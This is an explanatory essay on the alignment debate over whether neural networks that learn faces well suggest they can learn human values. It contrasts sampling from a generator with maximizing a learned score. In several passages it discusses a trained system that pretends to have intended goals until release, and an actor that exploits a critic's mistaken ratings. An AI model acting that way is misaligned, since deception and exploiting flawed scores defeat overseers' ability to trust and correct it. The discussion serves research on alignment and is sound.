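# Maximized versus sampled faces as an analogy for learning human values

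## Face generators, face recognizers and the claim that value is fragile

Neural networks that generate pictures of human faces have become a stock example in the AI safety argument over whether a machine could learn human values well enough for people to safely let it act on them. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), suggested that networks may learn values that well, since they learn faces so well. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, replied that the image a network scores as most face-like does not look human.

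Both statements can be true, because producing a typical face and finding the top-scoring one are different operations. The difference might matter for values because of the older claim that value is fragile, which Grace was disputing.

### The claim that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the same institute, published *Value is Fragile* on 29 January 2009 (the site Read the Sequences keeps a copy). He argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He meant that a mind with nearly all of human values, but one piece missing, could use a galaxy about as badly as a machine built only to make paperclips.

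In his best-known example, a mind has an almost complete specification of what humans care about that lacks only boredom, meaning the wish not to do the same thing over and over. The mind works out which experience rates highest by its own standards and replays it until the end of time, as far out into space as it can reach. Each replay is excellent, but a person would find the future as a whole pointless.

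Yudkowsky's companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, argues that an intelligent machine need not get bored, even though exploring is useful. A paperclip maximizer would use some of its resources to look for better ways to make paperclips. As the search yielded less, it would shift its effort to production, using the best method found so far again and again. Humans, on his account, evolved boredom as a device for exploring and now want novelty for its own sake, but a machine without that desire would have no reason to go on exploring once the search stopped helping. One commenter objected that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and like novelty mostly as a mark of status. That may be right about people, but it only affects the choice of boredom as an example.

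Yudkowsky gave other examples of minds that lack a single human value. A mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without having done either. Another mind might value everything people value except subjective experience, and make genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he did not know whether such a mind is possible. He claimed that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

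The entry on *complexity of value* at the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, compares the situation to dialing a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend. The comparison assumes the point at issue, because phone numbers have no near misses but many other things do, and someone has to show which kind of thing human values are. The 2009 essay doesn't really do this. Yudkowsky wrote that a full defense would draw on three quarters of his posts at the blog Overcoming Bias and would take more than a day to summarize, so he gave the conclusion and the examples.

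The claim matters for AI because nobody can write human values down in full. A developer who wanted a system to act on them would have to train them in, for instance by showing a network many outcomes or plans along with people's judgments of them. The network would then learn a value function, which scores outcomes or plans by how good people would find them. Because the examples are finite, this learned value function will differ somewhat from people's actual values, as Grace grants. If value is fragile, that difference may be enough for disaster. In her outline of the standard case for existential risk, fragility supports the step from "these systems will have goals" to "the outcomes they want will be about as bad as an empty universe". Other considerations also support that step, such as the worry that training may produce goals quite unlike the intended ones, but it is much weaker without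 fragility.

The claim also assumes that somebody or something pursues the slightly wrong goal as far as possible, as Yudkowsky's minds all do. They are close to what Grace calls utility maximization, which means always doing whatever maximizes a particular utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome), given one's beliefs. If the mind without boredom had only one free hour a week, it would spend that hour replaying its favorite experience and harm nobody. Much therefore depends on what full pursuit of a learned goal would look like, and the face networks offer an analogy for it.

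### How a network learns to produce faces

The website thispersondoesnotexist.com shows a new artificial portrait each time a visitor refreshes the page. Its creator, Phillip Wang, said in PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don't Exist* (2019) that he had put a pretrained model called StyleGAN online. Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia built StyleGAN and trained it on photographs of faces.

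The last three letters stand for generative adversarial network, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. It pairs two networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z) that, after training, resembles the training data. The discriminator, D, takes an image x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data rather than from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training repeats three steps:

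1. Feed random numbers to the generator to get a batch of fakes, and take a batch of real photographs.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the photographs and falls on the fakes.
3. Feed in fresh random numbers, and adjust the generator so that the discriminator's output rises on the new fakes.

As a formula, the two networks play a game over one quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's push down (E stands for an average):

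min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

According to *Generative Models* (2026), the scheme is attractive because it replaces the intractable problem of estimating how probable every possible image is with the feasible one of sorting images into real and fake. Sorting them is ordinary supervised learning, since the programmer knows which images are real.

It's worth being careful about what the discriminator measures, because it looks like the obvious candidate for a face-scorer. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

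D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is how probable the image is among the real data and p_g(x) how probable it is among the generator's outputs. If some kind of image is three times as common among the photographs as among the fakes, D gives it 3/4. Once the generator matches the data exactly, D is 1/2 for every image and carries no information at all. So a discriminator's output depends on the faults of the generator it trained against, and a high value means "more likely a photograph than one of this generator's fakes", which is not quite the same as "very much like a face".

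The proof that the game ends in a perfect match assumes networks of unlimited capacity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for convergence do not hold for real networks, and that practitioners rely on alternating updates and various stabilizing methods. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of one failure, in which the generator maps many different random inputs to the same image. People's confidence in face generators comes from looking at the faces they produce rather than from the proof.

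Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, described StyleGAN, which passes 512 random numbers through a small eight-layer network and uses the result to set the "style" of the picture at each layer of a second network. Extra noise at every layer determines incidental details such as where individual hairs fall. The output is 1,024 pixels on a side. One of the photo collections they used holds 70,000 portraits from Flickr, according to Which Face Is Real?'s *Methodology*. Karras and colleagues printed a page of results without picking out the best, and the average quality was high, including for eyeglasses and hats. For that page, though, they avoided the extreme regions of the network's style space, so the faces shown lean toward the typical end of what the network had learned. They did not do this when measuring image quality.

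Diffusion models reach a similar result without a discriminator. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, trained a network to undo the gradual ruin of a picture. Training takes a real image x₀, picks a step t between 1 and 1,000 at random, and mixes in that step's amount of random noise ε:

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

The number ā_t shrinks from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the settings in the paper, less than 1% of the picture's original strength is left at step 1,000. The network takes the noisy image and the step number and predicts ε, and training reduces the squared error of the prediction. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs a thousand rounds. In each round, the network predicts the noise in the image, and the program removes a small part of it and, except in the last round, adds a little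 fresh noise. One of the collections Ho and colleagues trained on was of celebrity portraits, and from it the program generated new faces.

Ho and colleagues pointed out that their procedure, which puts noise back in, resembles Langevin dynamics, a method from physics for drawing samples. Each Langevin step moves a little way uphill, toward more probable images, and then adds a random jolt. The jolts keep the procedure from climbing to the nearest peak and staying there, and in the long run it visits each region roughly in proportion to that region's probability. So a procedure can use the direction of higher probability at every step and still end at a typical image instead of the most probable one.

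Training either kind of generator takes a lot of optimization. Once trained, the generator makes a picture from random numbers using a fixed calculation, without searching for the best face.

### Drawing from a distribution and maximizing a score

A trained face generator defines a probability distribution over images. Some images are fairly likely, while the overwhelming majority, such as static or pictures of teapots, almost never come up. Sampling means drawing an image at random from this distribution. This is all one can easily do with an adversarial network, because it produces samples but no explicit probability for a given image.

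A face recognizer is any function, in a network, a brain or a person, that scores how face-like an image is. Unlike a generator, it cannot be sampled, but it can be maximized by searching for the image it scores highest. If a generator gives a monstrous image a probability of one in a billion when it should be zero, hardly anyone will ever see that image. But if a recognizer scores the same image slightly too high, the mistake may go unnoticed for as long as people use the recognizer on ordinary photographs, and then may determine which image a search returns.

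Suppose only five images exist, each with a made-up probability from a generator and a made-up score from a separate recognizer.

| Image | Probability of drawing it | Recognizer's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Face looking straight at the camera | 40% | 0.90 |
| B. Smiling face, turned slightly aside | 30% | 0.88 |
| C. Face with hat and sunglasses | 20% | 0.70 |
| D. Face half in shadow | 9.9% | 0.55 |
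| E. Tangle of eyes and noses, no head | 0.1% | 0.99 |

A thousand samples should contain about 400 copies of A, 300 of B, 200 of C, 99 of D and one of E. The average score of a sample is 0.82. Maximizing the score returns E every time, although E is the least likely of the five images. Choosing the most likely image is a third operation, which returns A every time and loses the variety that sampling gives.

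A middle ground between sampling and maximizing is to draw several samples and keep the one that scores highest. With ten draws, the winner is nearly always A, and E wins about 1% of the time. E wins about 63% of the time with a thousand draws and more than 99% with five thousand. The generator and recognizer are the same in each case, so the difference comes only from stronger selection.

Another option is to search for the highest score among images with a probability of at least 1%, which gives A again. The learned distribution of ordinary outputs then serves as a prior, which keeps the search near what is typical. (Goodfellow and colleagues, and Ho and colleagues, use "prior" differently, for the distribution of the random numbers that a generator starts from.) The drawback of a prior is that it excludes rare good images along with rare bad ones.

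The flaw in the table is made up. If the recognizer had scored E at 0.05, maximizing would have returned A, an acceptable result. Good scores on A to D, which together make up 99.9% of what anyone would see, can't show which of these two recognizers one has. That requires knowing how the recognizer scores E, and a real recognizer could be wrong about vastly more than five images. In Yudkowsky's story, the images correspond to whole futures and the recognizer to a mind's idea of the good. E corresponds to a single experience replayed forever, which almost nobody would stumble on by living in ordinary ways, but which a mind without boredom would score highest.

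## Grace's argument that learned concepts are accurate enough

Grace published her essay on 31 August 2022 at AI Impacts, a research project she runs, and posted it on 14 October to LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk write. She went through the standard case for existential risk from AI and listed gaps where she didn't know how one step led to the next. She allowed that other people may have filled some of them in writings she hadn't read. Faces come up in only a small part of the essay, where she asks whether a powerful AI system's goals would be as bad for people as the standard case supposes.

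### How close is close enough

People's values would probably still differ somewhat even if everyone could reflect for as long as they liked, so Grace concluded that human values fill a region in the space of possible values rather than a single point. If an AI system's values fall inside that region, then a future that follows them is, from your point of view, no worse in expectation than one that follows the values of other humans. It might still be a huge loss if your own values would produce something vastly better and you had expected to get some share of the future. But in that case, she wrote, you should worry about more general problems than AI.

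One person's values may also cover a region of possible values, because the same person could reach different conclusions depending on accidents in how they reflected. A slightly misaligned system might then have the values that some version of you would have reached. Grace described a still larger region of values that incentives can keep in line. Most of the time, even particularly evil people don't do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. She expected this region to be smaller for very capable AI systems, but not to vanish.

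So a person arguing for doom has to show that the error in an AI system's alignment will be larger than people can tolerate, not only that nobody can align a system perfectly. Nobody knows how much error people can tolerate.

However, the region may be wide in some directions and very thin in others, so treating it as a round target would be wrong.

People disagree about how much justice matters compared with mercy, but hardly anyone is indifferent to whether the inhabitants of a happy future are conscious. A learned value function could differ from a typical person's values no more than two neighbors' values differ from each other, and still be wrong about something on which almost everyone agrees.

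Grace wrote d for the distance between the human-like goals that developers try to train into a system and the goals it ends up with. She knew of two things that increase d. Training uses a finite number of examples, and it might accidentally produce a misaligned mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals of its own. Such a system might understand its situation and pretend to have the intended goals until people release it. Its real goals could be almost anything, so d would probably be unacceptably large. Her optimism about d therefore depends on developers avoiding such systems.

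If they do, she found it plausible that d is very small. People seem to learn a good part of their values from examples too, so the differences between people come from a similar process and may be similar in size. Developers could probably make the machine's learning more accurate than a person's if they wanted to, for instance by using more data. The things she had seen AI learn so far also seemed to her close to the real thing. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

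The comparison with human learning is weaker than it looks. Two children who see different examples have nearly the same kind of brain and the same inborn drives, so they tend to fill the gaps between examples in similar ways. A neural network has neither, and more data of the same kind may not make up for the difference.

As minor further evidence, Grace said she couldn't describe a utility function that would be an absolute disaster yet is close enough to a human one for training to produce it. She tried a slightly different concept of justice, and a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy. She also imagined a system that sees how often people do nothing, infers that they want things to stay much as they are, and crushes any effort to make things better. This last example seems more worrying than the other two because the system has drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate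 data, rather than getting a weight slightly wrong, and more footage of people doing nothing would not correct it.

The size of d also depends on where one measures it. Soares's objection is roughly that the error could be tiny across ordinary situations but large at the outcome an agent would pick.

### Noses and boredom

Yudkowsky's examples in 2009 were minds that lack one human value altogether. Grace replied that these show only that value does not survive "having components of it moved to zero", which she found a weird usage of "fragile". The examples don't imply much about smaller errors, which are what she expected from systems that train on a lot of data.

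A made-up calculation shows how different the two kinds of error can be. Suppose someone has 100 free hours to divide among ten activities. The true value of spending t hours on an activity is a·√t, where a is 1.1 for the person's favorite and 1 for the other nine. The square root represents boredom, since each extra hour of an activity adds less than the one before. A machine then plans the hours by maximizing a learned version of this function.

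| Learned value of t hours | Hours on the favorite | Hours on each other activity | True value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·t^0.5 (exactly right) | 11.9 | 9.8 | 31.95 |
| a·t^0.6 (boredom a little too weak) | 12.4 | 9.7 | 31.95 |
| a·t (no boredom) | 100 | 0 | 11.00 |

The small error reduces the value achieved by less than 0.01%, even though the machine maximizes the wrong function as hard as it can. Leaving out boredom reduces it by about two thirds. With 10,000 activities to choose from instead of ten, the machine without boredom would achieve only about 1% of the possible value, while the machine with the small error would still lose almost none. So Yudkowsky can be right about omissions and Grace right about small errors.

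The calculation favors Grace's argument in one respect, because the learned function has the right form and only one wrong number. If the function also gave a huge score to a worthless eleventh activity that nobody had tried, the machine would spend most of the hours on that activity.

Yudkowsky has at times claimed more than the boredom example supports. He wrote that if you start to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the future that an AI would create from it falls off rapidly. That claim is about small changes. But small changes to a program's text can delete a whole term or reverse a sign, so random byte changes may be nothing like the errors a network makes after training on many examples.

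Grace used generated faces as evidence about which errors trained networks make. She wrote that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all, but networks don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com are blatantly unusual in shape, "let alone noseless", and she included eight that she hadn't picked for quality. She acknowledged one exception, a person whose face was "neon green goo", and guessed that developers could make such failures pretty rare if they cared to.

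Eight pictures and one person's browsing aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, though Grace's impression matches the unselected samples that StyleGAN's developers printed. A rare failure that a website visitor can skip with one click could be much more serious in an agent that searches for whatever scores best.

Grace argues that an adult who writes down human values from memory and leaves out boredom is making the same kind of mistake as a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose. She guessed that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people had kept the conclusion without updating it for deep learning. She made the same point in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. When one of the hosts brought up stories in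 which a genie takes a badly worded wish literally, such as a wish to reach a café as quickly as possible, she replied that the systems she had in mind were more like a genie that watches you have a good trip to the café many times and then does that again.

A commenter on LessWrong defended Grace by interpreting her claim about faces narrowly. In the commenter's reading, she claimed that learned models of faces don't leave out anything important, though one might have expected them to in such a complex domain. On this reading, she didn't claim that the discriminators used to train face generators, or the classifiers used to detect faces, can withstand an adversary who searches for their mistakes. The commenter thought machine learning had borne out the narrower claim even though robust classifiers remain very hard to build, and doubted that alignment requires a training signal that can withstand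 arbitrarily capable adversaries.

That reading fits her text, and it limits what conclusions the faces can support. They show that a network can learn a complicated human concept from examples, including many details that nobody could have listed. But the network that generates the faces is a generator, whereas a learned value function gives scores, as a recognizer does, so extending the conclusion to value functions requires a separate argument.

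Grace also described what the world might look like if she is right. In one version, many superintelligent systems have goals that differ a little from those in their training, but you couldn't guess from a system's intentions whether it was an AI or a human. Events move much faster than before, but not obviously in a worse direction. In another, developers who train systems to care about what particular people care about usually succeed, as far as anyone can tell. In the most hopeful version, a wide range of values close to her own are also pretty good by her lights, and AI easily ends up with values in that range and creates a world about as good as the best possible utopia.

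These descriptions differ in strength. The first requires only that AI systems be no worse than other people would be, while the last contradicts the claim that value is fragile. The middle one is the easiest to check before anyone builds a superintelligent system, but the check could not rule out a system that only pretends to care.

Grace said in the Hear This Idea interview that none of her counterarguments was decisive. When she last worked through the numbers, she had put the chance of the world being destroyed at about 19%, and she thought her estimate might have risen since. Of the parts of the argument, she was most hopeful about the possibility that AI systems would end up without terrible goals.

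### Knowing human values and caring about them

Another LessWrong commenter objected that a superintelligent AI may not care about human values, even though it will have a good model of them, just as it will of chemistry or engineering. In the commenter's view, the problem was never whether an AI would learn human values. One participant in the discussion recalled explaining this almost every two weeks for a decade.

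Part of the trouble, as another commenter pointed out, is that people sometimes use "learn human values" to mean understanding them and sometimes to mean having them. A con artist, for example, may understand a victim's values very well without sharing them.

Grace distinguished between knowing human values and caring about them. She wrote that it remains important to train systems to care about what people care about, and her worry about mesa-optimizers is also a worry about systems that know the intended values but don't share them. But a face generator has no goals that could conflict with the pictures it makes, so its accuracy can't show whether training would make an agent pursue the values it has learned to describe.

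When the Hear This Idea hosts raised this distinction, Grace agreed that getting a system to care might be an extra problem, but she doubted the usual story of how deception would arise, in which a system realizes partway through training that it should behave as its developers want so that they don't destroy it. She pointed out that training changes the system's weights (the numbers that determine what a network does) whether or not the developers like its behavior. The system would therefore have to prefer some changes to others, and to tell them apart, it might need to understand how its own mind works. If its values didn't influence its behavior, training might also alter them in ways it didn't want.

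She added that the language models of the time seemed to reason better when prompted to reason aloud, which suggested that they would struggle to maintain a separate, hidden train of thought. That was a reasonable inference about those models, but it gives little assurance about later ones. Her point about weight changes is more general. It makes the scenario less plausible, though a system that understood its training well enough might still overcome the difficulty.

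In reply to the objection, others in the LessWrong discussion said that a superintelligent system might learn human values eventually, but perhaps too late for anyone to change its goals. Developers who want to use a learned value function as the system's goal need a good one earlier. On this view, Yudkowsky had doubted that they could get one, and the success of deep learning is good news. Whether he had doubted it depends on how one reads his argument with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard about smiling faces.

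### Hibbard's smiling faces

In 2001 Hibbard proposed building machines whose "primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans". Developers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then wire this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' behavior and unhappiness would discourage it.

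Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, and that molecular smiley faces would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky disputed this reply in *Magical Categories* (2008) with two arguments that are easy to mistake for one.

The first concerns what a machine can learn from labeled examples. He told a story, which he said might not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified all the remaining photographs correctly. But it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had taken the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny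 days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts every image into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Labeling one image rules out the half of the remaining concepts that give it the other label. Someone would have to label every possible image to single out one concept by elimination alone. A machine that learns from fewer examples must favor some concepts over others before it sees any data. Researchers call this preference its inductive bias.

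Yudkowsky then imagined training data made up of smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Later the machine, now superintelligent, encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One concept that fits the training data counts the molecular faces as smiles, and another does not. The machine's inductive bias determines which concept it adopts, but the right answer depends on what people want. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard found the answer obvious because Hibbard was silently consulting his own values about what a superintelligence should do. Someone sorting artworks might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint.

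Some cases raise considerations that never affected the training labels. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether it was murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

The counting argument correctly shows that learning needs a bias, but it doesn't show that neural networks have a bad one. StyleGAN learned to make convincing faces from a minute fraction of the possible images, so its bias must suit faces rather well. To that extent, Grace's evidence counts against the pessimism of 2008. It doesn't count against the molecular smiley faces example, though, because the pictures on the website resemble the training photographs. They are like the photographs the researchers held out in the tank story, which the network also classified perfectly.

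Yudkowsky's second argument assumes that Hibbard's machine has an exactly correct concept of a smile. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it has advanced nanotechnology, it can fix people's faces in permanent smiles and make copies. Hibbard revised his proposal in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine might then mass-produce things that, by its own concepts, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" More accurate learning doesn't help here, because the mistake is choosing smiles or agreement as the goal. Grace's system would instead learn people's values themselves, but developers would still need examples and labels that represent those values rather than people's approval.

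Participants in the 2022 discussion disagreed over which argument represents Yudkowsky's view. Some took him to mean that the machine would understand perfectly well what people wanted but wouldn't care. A commenter on the other side quoted his statement that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning the problem of conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully specify. On this reading, the machine fails to care about goodness because its developers could not teach it what goodness is. If they can teach it, or can get much closer than seemed possible in 2008, the strategic situation changes. The commenter concluded only that people might die for somewhat different reasons than Yudkowsky expected, not that alignment is easy.

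The same commenter thought another passage looked wrong in hindsight. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves would produce a program that plays winning ones. The commenter said that this is basically how AlphaZero, the chess program from Google's DeepMind, learns by playing against itself. An opponent replied that its predecessor AlphaGo had relied heavily on a search through possible moves as well as on the network. Either way, chess is easier to learn than values because the rules determine the result of every game, so training keeps correcting the network's mistaken judgments of positions, while nothing comparable corrects a machine's mistaken judgments of what is good.

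The two sides ended up closer than they had first appeared. Yudkowsky's defender accepted that the communication passage supported the other side better than the earlier quotations did, and that the emphasis may have shifted between 2008 and 2013. The defender also granted that the AI systems of 2022 were surprisingly good at picking up fuzzy human concepts while still incompetent at much else, but thought it very doubtful that AI would understand goodness while people could still shape its goals. In the defender's view, human values change so much on reflection that even a very smart person can't yet fully say what "good" means.

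Yudkowsky had given a further reason for doubt in a comment. A machine built to predict people will naturally form a category of things people approve of, but that category includes successful bribes and lies. The machine has no reason of its own to work out what people would want if they knew the facts and had time to reflect. Even so, he thought a machine could learn most of the information it needs about morality by observing humans, and that the remaining step, from what people approve of to what they would approve of on reflection, might be relatively short. This is close to Grace's position on how much examples can teach, but he did not expect a machine to take that last step unless its programmers made it.

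### A value function that people can consult

Matthew Barnett took up the dispute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. GPT-4 seemed to follow people's directions and respect moral constraints pretty well. Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should therefore conclude that aligning AI with human values is easier than they had thought. He cautioned at the start that he was not claiming they had expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values.

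Barnett distinguished between a system that merely understands values and a function that gives people the value of any outcome. The system may be of no use to them, because it might lie or stay silent. But they could, at least hypothetically, connect the function to a general-purpose maximizer to get a benevolent AI. Barnett argued that Yudkowsky had presented the complexity of human value as the main foreseeable difficulty in getting such a function. If GPT-4's answers about which outcomes are good are already about as reliable as an average person's, that difficulty is smaller than it once looked.

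This improves on the choice between knowing human values and caring about them, because a function that people can consult falls between the two. Developers can use such a function to train or check another system, which they can't do with hidden knowledge. But a system can give good moral advice without acting on it, so Barnett's claim is compatible with the objection that an AI may not care about human values.

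Soares replied that he only partly saw why it mattered that GPT-4 handles ethical questions about as well as it handles other tasks. He said this evidence would count against him if he had predicted that AI would struggle with questions such as how to get a woman in labor to the hospital when the car has a flat tire, but he denied ever arguing that understanding ethics was a hard part. Another commenter conceded more, saying that people in the field in 2007 had thought it impossible to safely extract even approximate human values in a convenient form, because only a superintelligence could do it and a superintelligence would kill them. The commenter said that language models had changed this by 2023.

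A third reply was that the precision needed depends on how powerful the system is. Values good enough for a chatbot might be far from good enough for a system that pursues them with much greater than human ability. Barnett answered that surviving advanced AI probably doesn't require a function that matches everything humanity would want on ideal reflection. This is Grace's question of how close is close enough, applied to GPT-4 instead of face generators.

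GPT-4 is better evidence than faces in one respect, because its answers concern values directly and people can ask it about cases they have just invented. But people thought of most of those cases and can judge them, which leaves open whether they can judge whole futures as well as they judge faces. Barnett's hypothetical also connects the function to a maximizer, which would generate cases itself.

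## Soares's reply that an agent seeks the maximum

Ronny Fernandez, a reader of Grace's essay, asked Soares and Yudkowsky on Twitter what they thought of it. Soares tweeted that he was glad Grace had said what she thought but was too busy to write more than a brief reply to each of the essay's four parts. His whole objection to the part on values, which contains the faces, was "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". On the other parts, he wrote that narrow systems that don't optimize can exist but won't matter, that ribosomes (the machinery with which cells build proteins) show that some great powers are out of reach only for lack of intelligence, and that people can't combine into superintelligent corporations.

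A commenter who copied the tweet to LessWrong asked Soares what he meant about faces. Soares replied that Grace seemed to be claiming that AI systems can figure out what a face is. He accepted that, but said that if you ask them for the "faciest possible thing", the result doesn't look much like a human face. He said this was one of many objections, another being whether anyone can aim a system at a human concept. That second objection is close to the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them, so even a complete defense of the face analogy would leave much of his position unanswered.

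Soares's remark makes a claim about images, which people can check, but it also assumes that a powerful agent with a learned goal would do something like asking for the faciest possible thing. Other people had to supply the argument for that assumption.

### Why anyone would want the top score

Another commenter thought the phrase "ask them for the faciest possible thing" was confused. A machine learning researcher might take it to mean the image a generator produces when its random inputs are set to their most probable values, which are all zeros. That image is a normal face. Soares could instead have meant the image that a discriminator or classifier scores highest. But nobody generates faces that way, so the commenter asked why that image should be the test.

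A commenter answered by comparing the situation to writing an essay. If you want to write a really good essay, you look for the one that is best by your standard of quality, rather than the one people are most likely to write. In the same way, an AI system that optimizes the world for some property looks for the state with the most of that property, however unusual it is.

The most likely essay would be useless. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. Each added word multiplies the product by a number below one, so the most likely texts are very short. If a one-word text has a probability of one in a million, and each word of a good 500-word essay has a probability of one in ten, the essay has a probability of 1 in 10^500. The commenter noted that the most likely essay is a single word or, after correcting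 for length, the same word repeated until the model reaches its length limit. So although the most probable setting of a face generator gives a good face, probability is not a reliable measure of quality in general.

A defender of Grace pointed out that neither a face generator nor a learned value function is itself an optimizer. The commenter with the essay example agreed but thought this irrelevant. People want a function that scores futures so that they can select high-scoring ones, and the commenter called it pretty useless otherwise. It must therefore stay accurate when somebody searches hard for its highest outputs, which is much more difficult than being accurate about typical cases. On this view, the real counterpart of a face generator is a function that draws futures at random from some prior distribution, and such a function doesn't identify which futures are good.

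"Pretty useless otherwise" is too strong. People could use a learned value function to veto plans that someone else proposes, which selects much less severely than a search for the best plan. But if a system keeps revising its plan until the function approves, the veto becomes a search, and the system may end up with a plan that exploits one of the function's mistakes.

Training a face generator is also a search of this kind, since it keeps raising the discriminator's output. The generator still produces realistic faces because the discriminator trains at the same time and learns to reject the odd images that it wrongly accepted before. One participant predicted that if developers stopped training the discriminator and continued training the generator, the images would become weird and nonhuman. The participant compared this to actor-critic systems, in which one network (the actor) chooses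 actions and another (the critic) estimates how good they are. Once people stop providing labels, the critic stops improving, and the actor can find actions that the critic wrongly rates highly. The prediction about faces was an untested guess, but developers do have plenty of photographs of real faces with which to correct a discriminator, whereas they have no records of good distant futures with which to correct a value function.

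The defender and the commenter with the essay example then discovered that they disagreed about optimization itself. The defender said that more optimization gives better results according to the objective, and that one has to invent fairly contrived scenarios in which it makes outcomes worse. The other commenter thought that such outcomes happen by default, and that most or all of the difficulty of alignment comes from aiming extreme optimization at objectives that aren't what people actually want. (The defender also expected future agents to plan more by sampling than by searching for a maximum.)

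### Erdil's question

In a recorded conversation with Fernandez about the essay, Ege Erdil asked a more concrete version of Soares's question. Would you trust the network behind Grace's pictures enough to let an arbitrarily powerful optimizer rely on it for its understanding of human faces? Erdil thought the answer was clearly no, even though people can't see anything wrong with the pictures.

Fernandez said he would trust the network to draw a human face even if the world depended on the drawing. Erdil replied that this tests the network on exactly the task it trained for, while an optimizer might take it into situations unlike any in its training. He gave the example of AlphaGo, which trained only to win games of Go. It is a poor guide to good moves when one side is far ahead, because it will win anyway and so plays more or less at random. Erdil said it also can't handle artificial positions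 that never come up in real play.

He also worried about rare mistakes, even in familiar situations. If a face generator produces one bad picture in a quadrillion attempts, it does almost no harm, and developers can retrain the network when they see the mistake. A powerful AI system's first serious mistake might be a catastrophe after which nobody could retrain it. Good average performance does not limit the damage from a single case. Erdil also mentioned a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that tried to stop a language model from writing passages in which people get injured. The researchers succeeded in almost all cases but could not reach the very high reliability they wanted.

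Fernandez found this less alarming than Erdil did. He had expected a superintelligent system to aim for a world with no value at all perhaps 70% of the times someone ran one, and he would feel pretty happy if the true rate were one mistake in a million. He distinguished a system that takes excellent actions 99% of the time and awful ones 1% of the time from a system whose every action helps to bring about an awful world. Erdil answered that many superintelligent systems would each make many decisions, so something would eventually go wrong.

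Erdil's worry about stakes is a good one, but it applies as much to a system that samples as to one that maximizes. If the value function is wrong about one case in a million, a sampler makes a catastrophic mistake once in a million decisions, whereas a maximizer might make it every time. The maximizer would then be the kind of system Fernandez feared, one that constantly steers toward a bad outcome.

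Erdil read Yudkowsky's example of boredom in this way too. He thought the danger was that a learned function would be wrong somewhere, an optimizer would push it very far, and people would get no chance to recover. He didn't consider the complexity of human values a problem in itself, because networks learn complicated functions all the time. He didn't expect most failures to leave the world valueless, and he was less worried about AI overall than Grace, though not because of her arguments.

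### Two measures of the distance between values

Erdil disliked expressing a difference in values as a single number, as Grace did with her d, because two sets of values that differ in any material way will disagree a lot about some possible world. Fernandez suggested a way to do it. Imagine that you have unlimited power and bring about the outcome that your own utility function U rates highest. Then imagine that a being with a different function V has that power and brings about its own favorite outcome. Judge both outcomes by U, and subtract:

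d = U(the outcome that maximizes U) − U(the outcome that maximizes V)

This number can be large even when U and V agree about nearly everything. In the earlier example with five images, suppose the recognizer's scores for A to D are exactly right, but E, the tangle of eyes and noses, should score 0.05 instead of 0.99. E makes up 0.1% of samples, so the average error on a random sample is 0.001 × 0.94, or less than a thousandth. But the recognizer scores E highest, while the best image by the true scores is A, at 0.90. By Fernandez's measure, d is therefore 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. If nothing could produce E, A would score highest under both functions and d would be zero, so the measure depends on which outcomes can be produced as well as on the values.

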